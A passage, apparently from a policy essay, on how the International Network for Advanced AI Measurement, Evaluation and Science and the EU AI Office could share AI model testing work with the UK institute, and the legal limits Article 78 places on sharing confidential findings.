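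Much of the shared work on methods could take place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes both the EU and the UK. If its members ran the same test on the same version of a model and got similar results, a careless error by one of them would be less likely. But a flaw in the shared test could mislead them all, and Beijing would hardly treat their agreement as independent confirmation. The network also has no legal power to obtain models, so its members would need the developers' consent or the Office's help.

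The law would limit how much the Office could help the UK institute. The institute is not a regulator, so Article 78 may not allow the Commission to share confidential information with it. British scientists could still work for the Office as independent experts, but they could not tell the institute what they had found.
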